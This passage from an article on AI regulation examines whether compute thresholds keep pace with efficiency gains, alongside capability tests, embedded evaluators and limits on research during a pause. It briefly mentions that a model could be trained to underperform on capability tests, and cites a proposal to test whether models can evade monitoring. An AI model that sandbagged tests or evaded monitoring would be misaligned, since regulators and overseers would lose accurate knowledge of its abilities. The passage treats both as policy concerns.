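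This is why Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some research for a pause to last more than a few months. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier. Such restrictions would be hard to verify in secret state programmes, and much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Better monitoring hardware may arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Even in the fastest case of 5.5 years, efficiency gains of 3× a year would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 420-fold over that time.

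A good reply to part of this argument is that the largest measured gains grew with compute, whereas the erosion example assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale. Suppose a new design improves on the transformer as the transformer improved on the LSTM, with a gain that rises 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the new design's compute. If the gain is 30-fold in a run of 10^26 FLOP, it is smaller in smaller runs, so matching today's capability would take 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a saving of about 12-fold rather than 30-fold. If efficiency then improved 3× a year, 10^24 FLOP would suffice after 2.0 years rather than 1.1.

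Gains of this kind favour whoever has the largest cluster, and large clusters are hard to hide. Heim and Koessler note that some improvements made after pretraining also work better on larger models. Barnett accepts that if dangerous capabilities take a lot of compute to run, they may be feasible only on clusters that governments already monitor. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. But monitoring the leading developers would not cover all of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that these developers together probably use less than half.

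The reply is more convincing about who will lead than about what small groups will be able to do. A company with 100,000 chips might stay far ahead of a group with 16, but the group could still reach a level of capability that governments consider catastrophic. Scale-dependent gains delay the group's reaching that level, by less than a year in the example above.

### A lower line and other triggers

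In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its Claude models of that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish advised lawmakers at the same time to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic has recommended since June. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic had described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish says that relying on that number alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules.

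According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the advice somewhat more credible. The burden on small companies would be limited if California kept its revenue test for the heavier duties. But the change would offset only 2.1 years of efficiency gains at 3× a year, or 1.3 years at 6×. The lower threshold would also have missed DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP including its extra training.

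A trigger based on capability could have covered R1. Regulators might cover any model that scored above a set level on a broad index or passed a specific test, such as one for hacking ability, regardless of its architecture or how little compute it took. The drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler add that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and that a company could train a model to do badly on the test. They therefore see compute thresholds and capability tests as complements.

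Dario Amodei's November proposals for US law rely more on outsiders. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological and cyber threats, and that independent evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan also wants direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model internally to develop the next one.

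Evaluators inside a company could verify the compute figures that governments now accept without checking, and compare old and new methods at the same level of performance, which outsiders can almost never do. They could also test models before release. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while its best public model scored 179.4. A count of operations would not have shown that difference, or the 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain could analyse only after the company published its curve.

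Giving evaluators access does not guarantee that the public learns anything, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report showed. To guarantee that, a law would have to require companies to let evaluators publish a few key figures. Even with such a law, evaluators at the largest companies would learn nothing about a better architecture at a company too small for any rule to cover. If that company released its model, public tests would probably expose the gain within weeks, but if it trained the model on a few hundred chips and kept it private, no rule now in force would require it to tell anyone.
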